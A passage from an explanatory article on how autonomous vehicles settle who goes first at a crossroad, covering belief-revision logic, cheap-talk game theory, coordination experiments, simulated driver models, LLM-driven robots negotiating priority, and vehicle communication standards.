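| **Agent 1 says "I will stop"** | Agent 2 passes: −4, 0 | Both continue and collide: −1000, −1000 |

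When both agents announce that they will yield, each responds to the other's message, ignores its own, and goes, so they crash. When both announce that they will go, they both wait for the same reason. Agents running identical programs would send identical messages, so messages alone do not break the symmetry.

Even a single message can fail if the sender does not consider its effect. Lorini's revision changes only the receiver's plausibility ranking of the situations. Suppose an optimistic agent 2 says "I will stop" but still finds all four situations equally plausible. Agent 1 believes the message and continues, but agent 2, judging by its best case, also continues, and they collide. Similarly, if a pessimistic agent 2 says "I will continue", agent 1 stops for it, but agent 2, judging by its worst case, also stops.

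Lorini assumes that revisions are public, so agent 2 knows that agent 1 has changed its mind. If agent 2 also takes agent 1 to be rational, agent 2 can work out what agent 1 will do and will then do what it said it would. A designer can avoid relying on this inference by having the vehicle commit to an action before announcing it.

### A reassurance that causes a collision

Lorini's own example of a message is harder to interpret. Agent 1 tells agent 2 that "if they both lose time, then there will be no collision". Agent 2 trusts agent 1 and revises its beliefs conservatively. Because a collision always costs both agents time, the message amounts to "there will be no collision", and Lorini proves that agent 2 comes to believe this.

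Lorini does not go on to ask what agent 2 then does. If it started with all four situations equally plausible, three now remain at the top:

| Agent 2's action | Plausible outcomes after the message | Agent 2's ranking of them |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Agent 2 passes alone | best |
| Stop | Agent 1 passes alone, or both stop | middle |

Even a pessimist now continues, because it no longer considers a collision plausible if it does. Yet it has learned nothing about what agent 1 will do. It still considers it plausible that agent 1 will continue, but only if the pessimist stops.

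This violates Hypothesis 5, which requires that agent 2's belief about agent 1 not depend on agent 2's own action. Agent 2's most plausible situations still include "agent 1 continues and agent 2 stops" but no longer include "both continue". Lorini's result about best responses then fails for pessimists. Stopping no longer counts as a pessimistic agent 2's best response to agent 1 continuing, because agent 2 has no plausible collision to compare it with.

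The reassurance does no harm if agent 1 stops, but if agent 1 is an optimist and drives on, it causes a collision even though it ruled one out. The same happens if a roadside unit sends the message to both agents and both believe it.

Whether "There will be no collision" is true depends on what both agents do, and agent 1 controls only its own action. It can guarantee the statement only by stopping, so it should say "I will stop". If the receiver starts with all four situations equally plausible, Hypothesis 5 still holds after a message about the sender's own action, because the message keeps or removes both situations in which the sender continues, and likewise both in which it stops. An engineer can restrict the vocabulary to such messages or have the receiver check Hypothesis 5 after every revision.

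### Making way for an ambulance

Some messages change what the receiver wants. In Lorini's example, agent 1 learns that agent 2 is an ambulance taking a patient to hospital. It radically revises its desires with "agent 2 does not lose time". This is true in only one of the four situations, the one in which agent 2 passes alone, so that situation moves to the top:

| Agent 1's ranking | Before | After |
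|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 passes alone | best | second |
| Agent 2 passes alone | middle | best |
| Both stop | middle | third |
| Collision | worst | worst |

Lorini shows that agent 1 now strongly desires that the ambulance not lose time, and still desires not to lose time itself, but no longer strongly.

If agent 1 still finds all four situations equally plausible, it now stops whether it is an optimist or a pessimist. An optimist stops because the best outcome of stopping is now better than the best outcome of continuing. A pessimist would have stopped anyway, to avoid the collision.

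A conservative revision would not have been enough. It moves only one situation to the bottom of the ranking, the worst one in which the ambulance loses time. That situation is the collision, which is already at the bottom, so the ranking stays the same and an optimistic agent 1 still drives into the junction.

The radical revision has its own danger once the model contains more than these four situations. It ranks every situation in which the ambulance loses no time above every situation in which it does, even if agent 1 swerves out of the way and hits a cyclist. A designer would have to prevent the revision from moving such outcomes up the ranking.

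Agent 1's best responses do not change, since passing alone is still better than a standstill. Both equilibria therefore remain, but the agents now agree about which is better.

The two vehicles can still fail to coordinate. Suppose the ambulance is pessimistic and does not predict how agent 1 will respond. It treats all four situations as equally plausible and stops to avoid a possible collision. Agent 1 has also stopped to let the ambulance through, so neither vehicle moves and the patient waits. The ambulance needs to know that agent 1 will stop, which agent 1 could tell it in a reply.

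### When a message deserves belief

So far we have assumed that the receiver believes every message. Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and do not bind the sender. A radio message from one car to another is cheap talk unless something, such as a penalty, holds the sender to it.

Rational agents can ignore such messages. If the receiver ignores everything, the sender may as well send noise, and if the sender sends noise, the receiver is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this a babbling equilibrium and note that one always exists. They consider it absurd for people who share a language. Such people start from what the words normally mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Cars from two manufacturers can do the same only if both companies give the messages the same meaning.

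Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether to believe an announced plan. A message is *self-committing* if the sender has an incentive to carry out the plan once the receiver believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it exactly when it is true. The table shows the results of both tests for agent 2's messages in the crossroad game.

| Message | If agent 1 believes it, should agent 2 keep its word? | Would agent 2 gain by sending it falsely? |
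|---|---|---|
| "I will continue" | Yes. Agent 1 stops, so agent 2 loses 0 by continuing and 4 by stopping | No, but it would lose nothing either. If it is going to stop, it loses 4 whatever agent 1 does |
| "I will stop" | Yes. Agent 1 continues, so agent 2 loses 4 by stopping and 1,000 by continuing | No. Both would continue, and it would lose 1,000 |

Both messages are self-committing. A selfish sender has no reason to lie in either one, so a false "I will stop" is more likely to come from a fault than from deliberate deception. The next section describes a simulation of such false signals.

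The case for believing "I will continue" is weaker, because it depends on a tie in the table of losses. The textbook version of chicken has no such tie, so even a driver who plans to swerve wants the other to believe "I will continue", and the message no longer shows which plan the driver has. Real crossings may well lack the tie too, because a vehicle that has stopped gains a chance to move off first if the other also stops.

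Aumann raised this objection with a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which requires both of them, and hunting rabbits. In Farrell and Rabin's version, each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. The message "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to believe it and hunt the stag prefers to do the same. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would also send it, because he gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts the stag. Aumann concluded that the message gives the listener no information. Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

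Aumann's argument is strong if the sender chooses its action before its message, because the message need not reflect the choice. If the sender sends the message first and then chooses its action, being believed gives it a reason to do what it said. An engineer can set this order in the software, but the receiver cannot observe it.

The message "I am an ambulance" describes the sender, and the receiver cannot rely on it alone because every vehicle at a crossroad would like to be taken for an ambulance. Farrell and Rabin illustrate the problem with two job applicants. An employer can believe what applicants say about their ability if able applicants want the demanding job and less able ones want the easy job. If they all want the demanding job, they all claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. The receiver at the crossroad therefore needs proof that an ordinary car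 cannot produce.

The same goes for claims of urgency. People are often more honest than this theory predicts. In *Transparency is overrated*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2017) had players in a coordination game report private information about themselves before choosing, and most reports were truthful. Software that a company tunes for short trips has no such tendency unless someone programs it in.

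### One speaker or two

Even when both messages are credible, a selfish agent prefers to send "I will continue", because it loses nothing if the other agent believes the message. If only one agent can speak, it goes first and the other waits, but if both can speak, both claim priority.

Experimenters have studied this with a game called the battle of the sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. As at the crossroad, the game has two equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. Insisting on one's own favourite corresponds to continuing, and giving in corresponds to stopping.

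*Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) compares play with no messages, messages from one player, and one or three rounds of messages from both players. Each message stated which action the sender planned to take. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes the usual design of such experiments. Players are matched at random with anonymous partners, so they cannot build a reputation, and they earn money according to their results. The survey also gives coordination rates from the 1989 experiment and later ones by the same team, including some with a stag hunt.

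| Who sends messages | Battle of the sexes: players coordinate | Stag hunt: both choose the stag |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% | almost never |
| One player | 95% | 53% |
| Both, one round | 55% | 90% |
| Both, three rounds | 63% | – |

In the battle of the sexes, players coordinate far better when only one of them sends a message, and they almost always reach the outcome the sender prefers. Cooper and colleagues observed more conflict when both players sent messages. Farrell and Rabin add that many players in the 1989 experiment announced plans that failed both of their tests, apparently hoping for a better result than either equilibrium offered, which may have made two-way messaging look worse than it is.

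In the stag hunt the order reverses, and messages from both players help more than a message from one, because the players agree on the best equilibrium and each only needs reassurance that the other will choose it. An ordinary crossroad is more like the battle of the sexes, but the ambulance case is similar to the stag hunt, because both agents want the ambulance to go first and each needs to know that the other will do its part.

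A small change to the game can weaken reassurance, though. Crawford reports that Clark, Kay and Sefton repeated the stag hunt but made a player hunting rabbits strictly better off if the other went for the stag. Players announced the stag just as often as before, but the announcements were far less credible. This supports Aumann's objection and suggests that the tie in the crossroad game matters too.

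#### What talking is worth at the crossroad

Crawford also describes a model by Farrell that predicts the battle-of-the-sexes results well. Both players announce a plan at the same time, in one or more rounds. They carry out the first pair of announcements that forms an equilibrium. If no round produces such a pair, they choose at random, as they would without talking.

In the one-shot crossroad game, this kind of talk achieves nothing. If the talk fails, each agent expects to lose 4, the same as it loses by giving way. An agent therefore gains nothing by announcing "stop", and both always announce "continue".

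Talking becomes useful when failure costs more than giving way. In the repeated game of the previous section, where agents choose at random until at least one of them moves, each loses about 33. Let *L* be the loss if talking fails, and *r* the probability that the other agent announces "continue". Then:

loss from announcing "continue" = *rL*

loss from announcing "stop" = 4*r* + (1 − *r*)*L*

The two are equal when *r* = *L* ÷ (2*L* − 4), which is about 0.53 for *L* = 33. The announcements are then compatible about half the time. The same calculation works for more rounds, with the new expected loss as *L* each time.

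| Rounds of announcements | Expected loss for each agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.1 |

The loss approaches 4 but never falls below it, even if messages are free and instant. An agent can guarantee itself a loss of 4 without sending any messages by always giving way. With the shared coin from the previous section, each agent's loss is only 2.

Two agents can use messages to simulate a coin flip. In a footnote, Farrell and Rabin suggest that each player name "odd" or "even" at the same time, where a match selects one equilibrium and a mismatch selects the other. At a crossroad, a match could mean that the vehicle on the right goes first. If one agent picks at random, the other cannot improve its chances unless it hears that choice before sending its own. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would settle a dispute this way, since each would argue for their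 own preferred outcome, but cars will do it if their manufacturers agree to program it.

Designers can also allow only one agent to send a message. Charness points out that with one-way messages in the battle of the sexes, the outcome depends on who sends the message. Choosing the sender is therefore the same problem as choosing who goes first, and it requires a priority rule or a coin flip.

A third party can also make the suggestion. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio that Crawford reports, players received a public, non-binding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the game had several equally good and fair equilibria, 98% coordinated on the suggested one, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When the suggested equilibrium was unfair, only 16% did. A roadside unit that advises human drivers may have the same problem, since every suggestion at a crossroad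 makes somebody wait.

None of these players risked a crash. In the battle of the sexes, players earn nothing whichever way they fail to coordinate, whereas at the crossroad they lose 4 if both wait and 1,000 if they collide. Even with one speaker, 5% of pairs failed to coordinate. That rate would be too high at the crossroad even if only one in ten of those failures were a collision.

### When signalling pays on the road

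In traffic, a vehicle can also go without signalling. Researchers at the University of Leeds simulated a lane change to study when signalling is the better choice. A joining vehicle tries to move in ahead of a vehicle in the main lane. Each acts only to improve its own result, which depends on comfort, distance, speed and, for the joining vehicle, waiting time. The penalty is 250 for a crash and around 1 or less for an average encounter.

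*Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, 2024) studies signals from a main-lane vehicle to a vehicle trying to join the lane. The main-lane vehicle first allows or blocks the move, and the joining vehicle then joins or waits. The joining vehicle does not know whether the other driver is paying attention or is willing to let it in, so it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using either the other vehicle's acceleration alone or acceleration together with eye contact and gestures. The researchers ran 30,000 encounters under each condition.

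When neither vehicle knew the other's preferences and limits, full communication reduced the average loss from 1.15 to 1.02 for the main-lane vehicle and from 0.97 to 0.83 for the joining one. When each vehicle knew this information, observing the other's acceleration provided most of the benefit, and explicit signals added no clear improvement. Explicit messages may therefore be most useful between vehicles that lack this information, such as cars from different companies.

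The effect on safety is less certain. Crashes between vehicles that knew little about each other fell from 14 to 9, while near misses rose from 63 to 74. Bitar and colleagues suggest that communication led the joining vehicle to take more calculated risks and fewer catastrophic ones. Both changes could easily be due to chance, since there were so few events in 30,000 encounters.

The study also does not show that selfish vehicles would signal honestly, because the researchers, not the main-lane vehicle, set the probability of each gesture. An attentive driver makes a friendly gesture 80% of the time if willing to cooperate and 20% of the time if unwilling. Such a gesture multiplies the odds of cooperation by four, from 1.5 to 1 to 6 to 1, but an agent in the crossroad game needs odds of 249 to 1 before it should continue.

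In Bitar's *To Signal or Not to Signal?* (2026), the joining vehicle could either signal and let the other vehicle respond, or force its way in without warning and still abort if necessary. The table shows results from 300,000 encounters per column between vehicles that did not know each other's preferences and limits.

| | No communication | Joining vehicle always signals | Joining vehicle signals or forces its way in |
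|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 0.63% | 0.43% | 0.19% |
| Crashes | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Average loss, joining vehicle | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Average loss, main-lane vehicle | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The joining vehicle chose to signal in only 38% of encounters. Forcing its way in also made the encounters safer. When the joining vehicle always signalled, 115 encounters ended in a crash because it moved in while the main-lane vehicle was blocking it. In the matching encounters where the joining vehicle could force its way in, Bitar found no crashes, and in 87 of them the main-lane vehicle would have let it in. By moving first, the joining vehicle made yielding the better option for the main-lane vehicle.

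When the joining vehicle started to force its way in and then gave up, it lost about 2.6 times as much on average as when it signalled and waited. When the vehicles knew each other's preferences and limits, the main-lane vehicle's average loss rose from 0.72 to 0.76 if the joining vehicle could force its way in.

This advantage of silence probably does not carry over to a crossroad, because it comes from the rules of the lane change. There, the vehicles act in turn, and only the joining vehicle can force its way in. The main-lane vehicle cannot block a forced move and can only follow, or punish the other by tailgating. At a crossroad, both vehicles can force their way in, and each may fail to see the other doing so in time. If both stay silent and go, they collide. Vehicles in a lane change also travel in the same direction, so the one behind can often make room by slowing a little, while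 two vehicles on crossing paths may have to stop.

The result applies better to a crossroad once one vehicle can no longer stop and the other can see this. Aborting is also harmful at a crossroad, since a vehicle that enters the junction and then hesitates blocks the road for both. Explicit messages are most useful earlier, while both vehicles can still stop and each knows little about the other.

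## Comparing movement, priority rules and signals in one simulated crossing

Most of the models and experiments described so far each deal with one way of settling who goes first, so their results are hard to compare. Schumann and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and the robotaxi company Waymo, built movement, priority rules and signals into one model of a driver and ran two copies of it at the same crossing. The first section described their results for movement alone. The other conditions show when a rule or a signal improves on movement alone.

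### A driver that avoids surprise

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience about how living things choose their actions. It assumes that an organism has a model of the world, including the observations it prefers to make, and acts to make its observations as unsurprising as possible. For a driver, the preferred observations are a steady speed, the right lane and nothing in the way. The program calculates surprise as a number, which is extremely high for a crash even when the crash is predictable.

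The simulated driver gives every plan a score with two parts:

score of a plan = how well the expected outcomes match the preferred ones + how much the driver expects to learn

The theory calls the first part pragmatic value and the second epistemic value. The negative of their sum is the expected free energy, which the driver tries to minimise. Because information counts towards the score, a driver may do something just to find out more. An earlier Waymo paper, *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), used the same principle to simulate a driver passing an object that blocks the view and a driver dividing attention between the road and another task.

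Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, describe the model's cycle in five steps:

1. **Observe.** The driver observes the other car and updates its beliefs about the car's position and speed by Bayes' rule.
2. **Generate plans.** It draws up many candidate sequences of braking, accelerating and steering.
3. **Predict.** For each plan, it predicts where both cars will be. It assumes that the other car will roughly keep its speed and direction and obey the traffic rules.
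4. **Score.** It scores each plan and finds the best one.
5. **Replan only if necessary.** It keeps its current plan until enough surprise has built up.

For the last step, the driver keeps a running total:

new total = old total + λ × (best possible score − expected score of the current plan)

When the total reaches 1, the driver switches to a new plan. The constant λ sets how quickly the driver reacts. If the current plan adds 0.1 per step, the driver replans after ten steps, and if it adds 0.5, after two. The driver reacts faster to an obvious danger than to a vague one, much as people do. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, by Schumann, Engström and colleagues, describes the single-driver version of the model, which uses steps of 0.2 seconds and plans about six seconds ahead.

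This driver predicts the other car's movement and responds to it. Unlike a level-k driver, it does not work out what the other driver thinks it will do. Schumann and colleagues suspect that explicit reasoning about another driver's thinking matters less in traffic than many researchers have believed.

### When a driver asks and when it answers

The simulated drivers have two signals, one for asking whether the other driver will yield and one for saying "I will yield". The model doesn't specify whether these signals are eye contact, a wave or something else.

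Asking is worthwhile if the answer would remove enough uncertainty. If a driver believes that the other will yield with probability *p*, it expects an answer to be worth

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

The value of an answer is highest, at about 0.69, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to zero when the driver is certain. Sending a signal carries a penalty of 0.125, so asking is worthwhile when *p* is between about 3% and 97%. At a stop sign, the penalty is ten times as high until the driver has stopped, which is more than any answer is worth, so the driver has no reason to ask before stopping.

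A driver that believes the other is asking, and that expects to arrive second, incurs a penalty of 10,000 if it stays silent. It incurs the same penalty if it signals that it will yield but intends to go first. Both penalties are much larger than the penalty for signalling, so the drivers answer honestly. Honesty is therefore an assumption of this model, not an answer to the previous section's question of whether a selfish sender would be honest.

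Where no priority rule applies, a driver decides whether it is second through a partly random comparison of the two arrival times. The probability that it considers itself first is about 0.82 if it is half a second ahead and 0.5 if the times are equal. This randomness helps two identical drivers stop mirroring each other.

A driver that sees a yielding signal replans immediately instead of waiting for its surprise total to reach 1. When it is fully convinced that the other car is yielding, it reduces the weight of predictions in which that car crosses first to a fiftieth of normal. It applies the same reduction to predictions in which the other car breaks a priority rule, so a clear signal affects its predictions as much as a rule does. If the two conflict, the driver follows the signal and may cross even if the rule gives the other car priority.

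### One crossing under four conditions

The cars again approached at 10 metres per second. One started 65 metres away, and the other started the same distance away or 1.5, 3, 5, 15 or 25 metres further back. Schumann and colleagues ran each of these six starts 50 times under each of four conditions, for 1,200 runs in total.

| What the drivers could use | Deadlocks from a level start | Results with a lead |
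|---|---|---|
| Movement only | about 48% | The leading car always went first with a lead of 5 metres or more |
| Stop signs and "first come, first go" | 20% | Some deadlocks, and sometimes the trailing car went first, even with large leads |
| Movement and signals | 0% | Every run succeeded, though with small leads the leading car sometimes gave way |
| Stop signs, "first come, first go" and signals | 0% | A few deadlocks |

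The paper gives the first figure as "489%", an obvious misprint. Each of the 50 runs counts for 2%, so the percentage must be even, and the most likely figure is 48%, or 24 runs.

The differences at a level start are too large to be due to chance. Signals alone had no failures in 300 runs, but the method could still fail occasionally, since one that failed in 1% of encounters would have about a 5% chance of matching that record.

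Drivers in the movement-only condition still relied on some rules, because they expected each other to stay in lane and keep to the speed limit. In one run with a lead of 5 metres, these expectations helped decide who went first. The trailing driver allowed for the leading car slowing down, which is legal. The leading driver gave little weight to the trailing car speeding up, because that would have broken the limit. Surprise therefore built up faster in the trailing driver, which braked after 3.8 seconds. The leading driver noticed this 0.6 seconds later and crossed without braking.

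When one car led by 5 metres or more, adding stop signs and a priority rule worsened the outcome, because movement alone had settled all of these encounters while delaying only one car. Stop signs delayed both cars and still left some encounters deadlocked. The comparison does not show how much of this is due to the rule itself, because every reported condition with "first come, first go" also had stop signs. The appendix defines a version without stop signs, in which each driver compares the two cars' arrival times when it is 20 metres from the crossing. That version would suit autonomous vehicles better, but the published results do not cover it.

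### How a priority rule can cause a deadlock

In the model, "first come" means "closer to the crossing". Each driver keeps checking which car is closer until its car has slowed to less than 1 kilometre per hour at the stop sign, after which its decision about who has priority is fixed. The two drivers judge the order separately, at different moments and from imperfect measurements.

Stop signs often work when neither car starts ahead. They make both cars brake hard, which gives small random differences time to grow. The rule then lets a driver act on a lead that would otherwise be too small to rely on. In one run, a car that was only slightly ahead when it stopped went first because its driver expected the other to stop too and then wait.

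In another run, one driver stopped after 10.8 seconds and judged that the other car was ahead. The other driver stopped 0.6 seconds later and judged that the first car was ahead. Both followed the rule correctly, but because they disagreed about which car was ahead, each permanently gave priority to the other and neither moved.

Schumann and colleagues think deadlocks with a large lead have a different cause, probably the variation in where drivers stop. A driver can stop anywhere between about 19 and 4 metres from the centre of the crossing. If the leading driver brakes early and stops near the far end of this range, while the trailing driver brakes late and hard and stops near the crossing, a lead of 15 metres can disappear. If the cars end up almost level, the drivers can misjudge the order and deadlock.

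If the late braker ends up clearly closer, it takes priority. In the published example, both drivers believed they had priority, because the leading one had stopped while still ahead. The late braker drove on, and the other driver gave up its claim and braked. Because people also sometimes take another road user's caution as yielding and push ahead, Schumann and colleagues do not dismiss this behaviour as a quirk of the model.

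Collisions occurred in only 0.833% of simulations in this setting, but at that rate the expected loss in the crossroad game would be 8.3, about twice the loss from stopping. A company could also tune its cars to gain priority by braking late. Giving priority to the car that first passes a line further back would remove this advantage, but it would reward speeding up to the line.

Some rules cause a deadlock even if everybody reads the situation correctly. *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study of messages from automated vehicles, includes a crossing without signs. Under German traffic law, vehicles from the right go first there, and anyone turning left must let oncoming traffic pass. With three vehicles at the crossing, each has to wait for another.

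Signals can resolve a deadlock in which both drivers give priority to each other. In one run with stop signs and signals, this deadlock lasted until one driver asked and the other signalled that it would yield. A conflict in which both drivers claim priority is harder to resolve with signals. When this happened in another run, neither driver had a reason to signal, because the model has no signal for "I will continue". One of them eventually noticed that they were about to collide and gave way.

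### A car that signals and drives on

To test the effect of a false signal, Schumann and colleagues replaced one of the simulated drivers with a car that signalled it would yield but kept a constant speed. The other driver started up to 10 metres ahead of this car, and most collisions occurred when that lead was between about 3.5 and 5.5 metres.

In one example, the driver had a lead of 4 metres. At 4.4 seconds, it trusted the signal and decided to accelerate slightly and cross. It was then about 21 metres from the centre of the crossing and could still have stopped. The other car did not slow down, and the driver gradually stopped trusting the signal. It braked at 5.8 seconds, when it had at most 7 metres left and could no longer stop in time.

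The size of the cars roughly determines the upper end of the dangerous range. Two cars crossing at right angles at the same speed miss each other only if the lead is greater than one car's length plus one car's width. For cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, that is 6.3 metres. If the leading driver speeds up a little, a slightly shorter lead is enough.

With a lead below 3.5 metres, the driver became suspicious earlier and braked in time, probably because the other car would have had to brake harder to let it through. With a lead of 1 metre, the other car has to drop back several metres and its failure to brake soon becomes obvious, whereas with a lead of 5 metres it needs to drop back only a little, so the false signal remains believable for longer. The false signal is therefore most dangerous when the driver's lead is just short of what it needs to cross safely without help.

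In the model, a false signal also has a lasting effect. A signal the driver observes counts as eight pieces of evidence, while each time step without one counts as only 0.15 against it. Offsetting one signal therefore takes about 53 steps without a signal, or more than ten seconds. The other car's movement does not directly change the driver's belief based on the signal. It only makes the predicted yielding less plausible, since the car would have to brake harder and harder.

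Schumann and colleagues do not report matching runs in which the car drove on without signalling, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the signal caused. Their study of emotion comes closer to testing misplaced trust in a rule. The simulated driver was on the priority road with a lead of 3.25 metres, and in 64 of the 128 runs the other car ignored a give-way sign. In one example the driver braked after 5 seconds and avoided a crash, while in another it braked after 5.2 seconds and crashed. Schumann and colleagues mention only the ignored sign when describing this test, but they add in a figure caption that the car also signalled falsely, so the driver may have trusted the sign, the signal or both.

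### What two copies of one model can show

The model imitates human drivers, and the tests involved no real vehicles. Human data support the single-driver version, which Schumann, Engström and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* (2026) as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. According to the 2025 preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, the researchers adjusted the model's settings by hand to match people's behaviour in two situations, and it then did well in a third, at an intersection. They have not compared the two-driver version with human data.

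Both drivers also use the same model, with the same rules and signal meanings, apart from chance differences such as which plans they sample. Cars from two companies might use different models, rules or signal meanings.

Signals probably work better in the simulation than they would on a road, because distance does not make them harder to see and drivers never misunderstand them by accident. Only signals change a driver's belief about whether the other intends to yield, so a driver may ask a car 25 metres behind whether it will yield. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call their treatment of signals a proof of concept.

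The researchers also changed the setting for how closely drivers keep to their preferred speed, to prevent deadlocks caused by the search for plans rather than by any risk of collision. This is reasonable in a study of disagreements between drivers, but it makes the deadlock rates depend partly on tuning, so the ranking of the four conditions is more informative than the exact percentages. Three of the six researchers worked for Waymo, which also paid for part of the work at Delft and has patent applications that may cover the techniques.

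### Robots that talk at an intersection

Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra (2025), in *GameChat*, compared rules and messages for two simulated robots at a narrow intersection. Each robot was taking someone to a hospital, an airport or a grocery shop, in that order of urgency, and their tasks were never equally urgent. The robots started level or with either one 25 centimetres further back. The combinations of tasks and starting positions made 18 versions.

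| Method | Deadlocks in 18 versions | More urgent robot went first | Time until both arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 6 | 50% | 12.4 s |
| The nearer robot goes first | 0 | 50% | 11.6 s |
| Conversation before a collision is imminent | 0 | 100% | 11.8 s |
| Conversation once a collision is already imminent | 0 | 100% | 11.9 s |

Six of the 18 versions had a level start, so the six deadlocks fit what Schumann and colleagues found for movement alone. The rule worked every time, probably partly because each robot received the other's position from the simulation, so both agreed about which was nearer. The robots also did not have to stop first, so neither could change the order by braking late. Mahadevan and colleagues assume that exact ties never happen because tiny numerical errors always separate the robots, but this helps only if both robots detect the same difference.

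In this test, the rule had already prevented every deadlock, and conversation let the robots choose the better order. Negotiating the order took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer overall than following the rule. The conversations, between two copies of the language model GPT-4o mini, lasted about 2.8 seconds on average. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second covers less than a metre in that time, but a car at 10 metres per second covers 28 metres, over 40% of the approach in the Delft and Waymo simulation. The robots were also honest about their tasks, and Mahadevan and colleagues warn that a dishonest robot could exaggerate its urgency.

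In *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025), language models drove simulated cars with and without messages. In a red-light scenario, untrained drivers crashed 93% of the time without messages and 60% with them. Drivers that reviewed failures together and agreed on a strategy had no crashes in that scenario and crashed 7% of the time in a left-turn scenario. In both scenarios, the messages mainly helped drivers learn about traffic they could not see.

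Talking was less reliable when drivers had to negotiate. After each had learned from its own mistakes, they crashed in 33% of highway-exit runs when silent and 54% when talking. Cui and colleagues suspect that poorly learned messages added noise. The results varied widely between training runs. The joint reviews were tested only with messages, so the gains may come from the training, the messages or both. The drivers used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so their crash rates are weak evidence about current models. After training together, some drivers replaced long messages with short ones such as "hold" and "go", which are close to the two choices in the crossroad game.

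Human drivers may not respond to a yielding signal as strongly as the simulated ones. *Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compared drivers who met an automated car at intersections and saw either no message, a message on the outside of that car, or a message on a display inside their own. When the automated car insisted on going first, drivers slowed more if the "Yield" message appeared inside their own car than if it appeared on the automated car. When the automated car gave way, the type of message did not significantly affect how much drivers changed speed. But drivers without messages approached more slowly on average, so messages may have made the others more confident before either car had to give way.

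## Designing an exchange that survives lost and false messages

In the simulated crossing, distance never hid a signal and no driver misread one. Radio is less dependable, because a lorry can block it and a busy channel can drop messages. Vehicles that coordinate by radio therefore need an exchange that still works when messages are lost and does not end in a crash when one is false. The designer has to decide what the vehicles reveal, which one transmits first, when a decision becomes final, and what a vehicle does if it receives no answer.

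### How much to reveal

Vehicles can settle many conflicts without revealing everything they know and want. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) proposes a sequence of steps, each requiring more cooperation and leaving less privacy than the last. Each agent keeps a set of possible worlds, much like Lorini's list of situations, and records which source supports each belief, such as its radar or a message. It looks for a strategy that achieves its goals in all of these worlds. If it finds none, it asks the other agent for information that would rule out some of the worlds.

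In one example, car A has an obstacle ahead in its lane, and car B is approaching from behind in the lane to A's left. A should move into that lane behind B if B is fast, and ahead of B if B is slow.

| Step | What the cars share | How it settles the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observations | A's radar and lidar disagree about B's speed. B reports that it is fast, so A waits for it to pass |
| 2 | Parts of the plan | A knows that B is fast but fears it may brake. B replies that it will not |
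| 3 | Goals | B does not reveal its plan. A explains what it wants, and B agrees to adopt that goal |
| 4 | Which goals to give up | A wants to change lanes at once and B wants to stay fast. They keep the most valuable set of goals that they can achieve together, so A waits |

The first step would have prevented the crash at the yellow light described earlier, where one car was wrong about when the light would change. It also helps when two cars each believe they arrived first. But two cars that start level at the crossroad may agree on every fact and already know each other's preferences. Only the fourth step applies to them. It ends in a tie because "agent 1 passes" and "agent 2 passes" are equally valuable in the crossroad game, so the cars still need a priority rule or a coin toss.

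In the first step, A settles the disagreement between its sensors by trusting B's report more than its own lidar, so a false report would mislead it. In the formal model, every message is guaranteed to arrive.

### What the standards cover

Cars from different companies need a common message format before they can exchange any of this. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body, adopts four classes of cooperation from SAE, its counterpart for vehicle engineering:

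- **Status-sharing:** a vehicle broadcasts its present position and speed.
- **Intent-sharing:** it broadcasts what it plans to do, for instance its planned path.
- **Agreement-seeking:** it proposes a joint manoeuvre, which the others can accept or refuse.
- **Prescriptive:** an authorised vehicle, such as an ambulance on a rescue mission, directs the others, which still check the message before acting on it.

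Connected vehicles on the road today rely mainly on the first class, messages about position and motion, so each vehicle has to guess what the others will do next (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *MIND-CAVs*). The formats for the next two classes are recent. SAE issued the first edition of its *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* in March 2023. That year, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues still described the work at SAE and ETSI as in its early stages. ETSI's document is preparation for a standard and draws on message formats that research projects have tried out.

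A designer can therefore expect another connected car to share its speed, but not its plans. A car also has to be safe around vehicles that send nothing. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2021) likewise states that nothing in it implies that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

### Who speaks first

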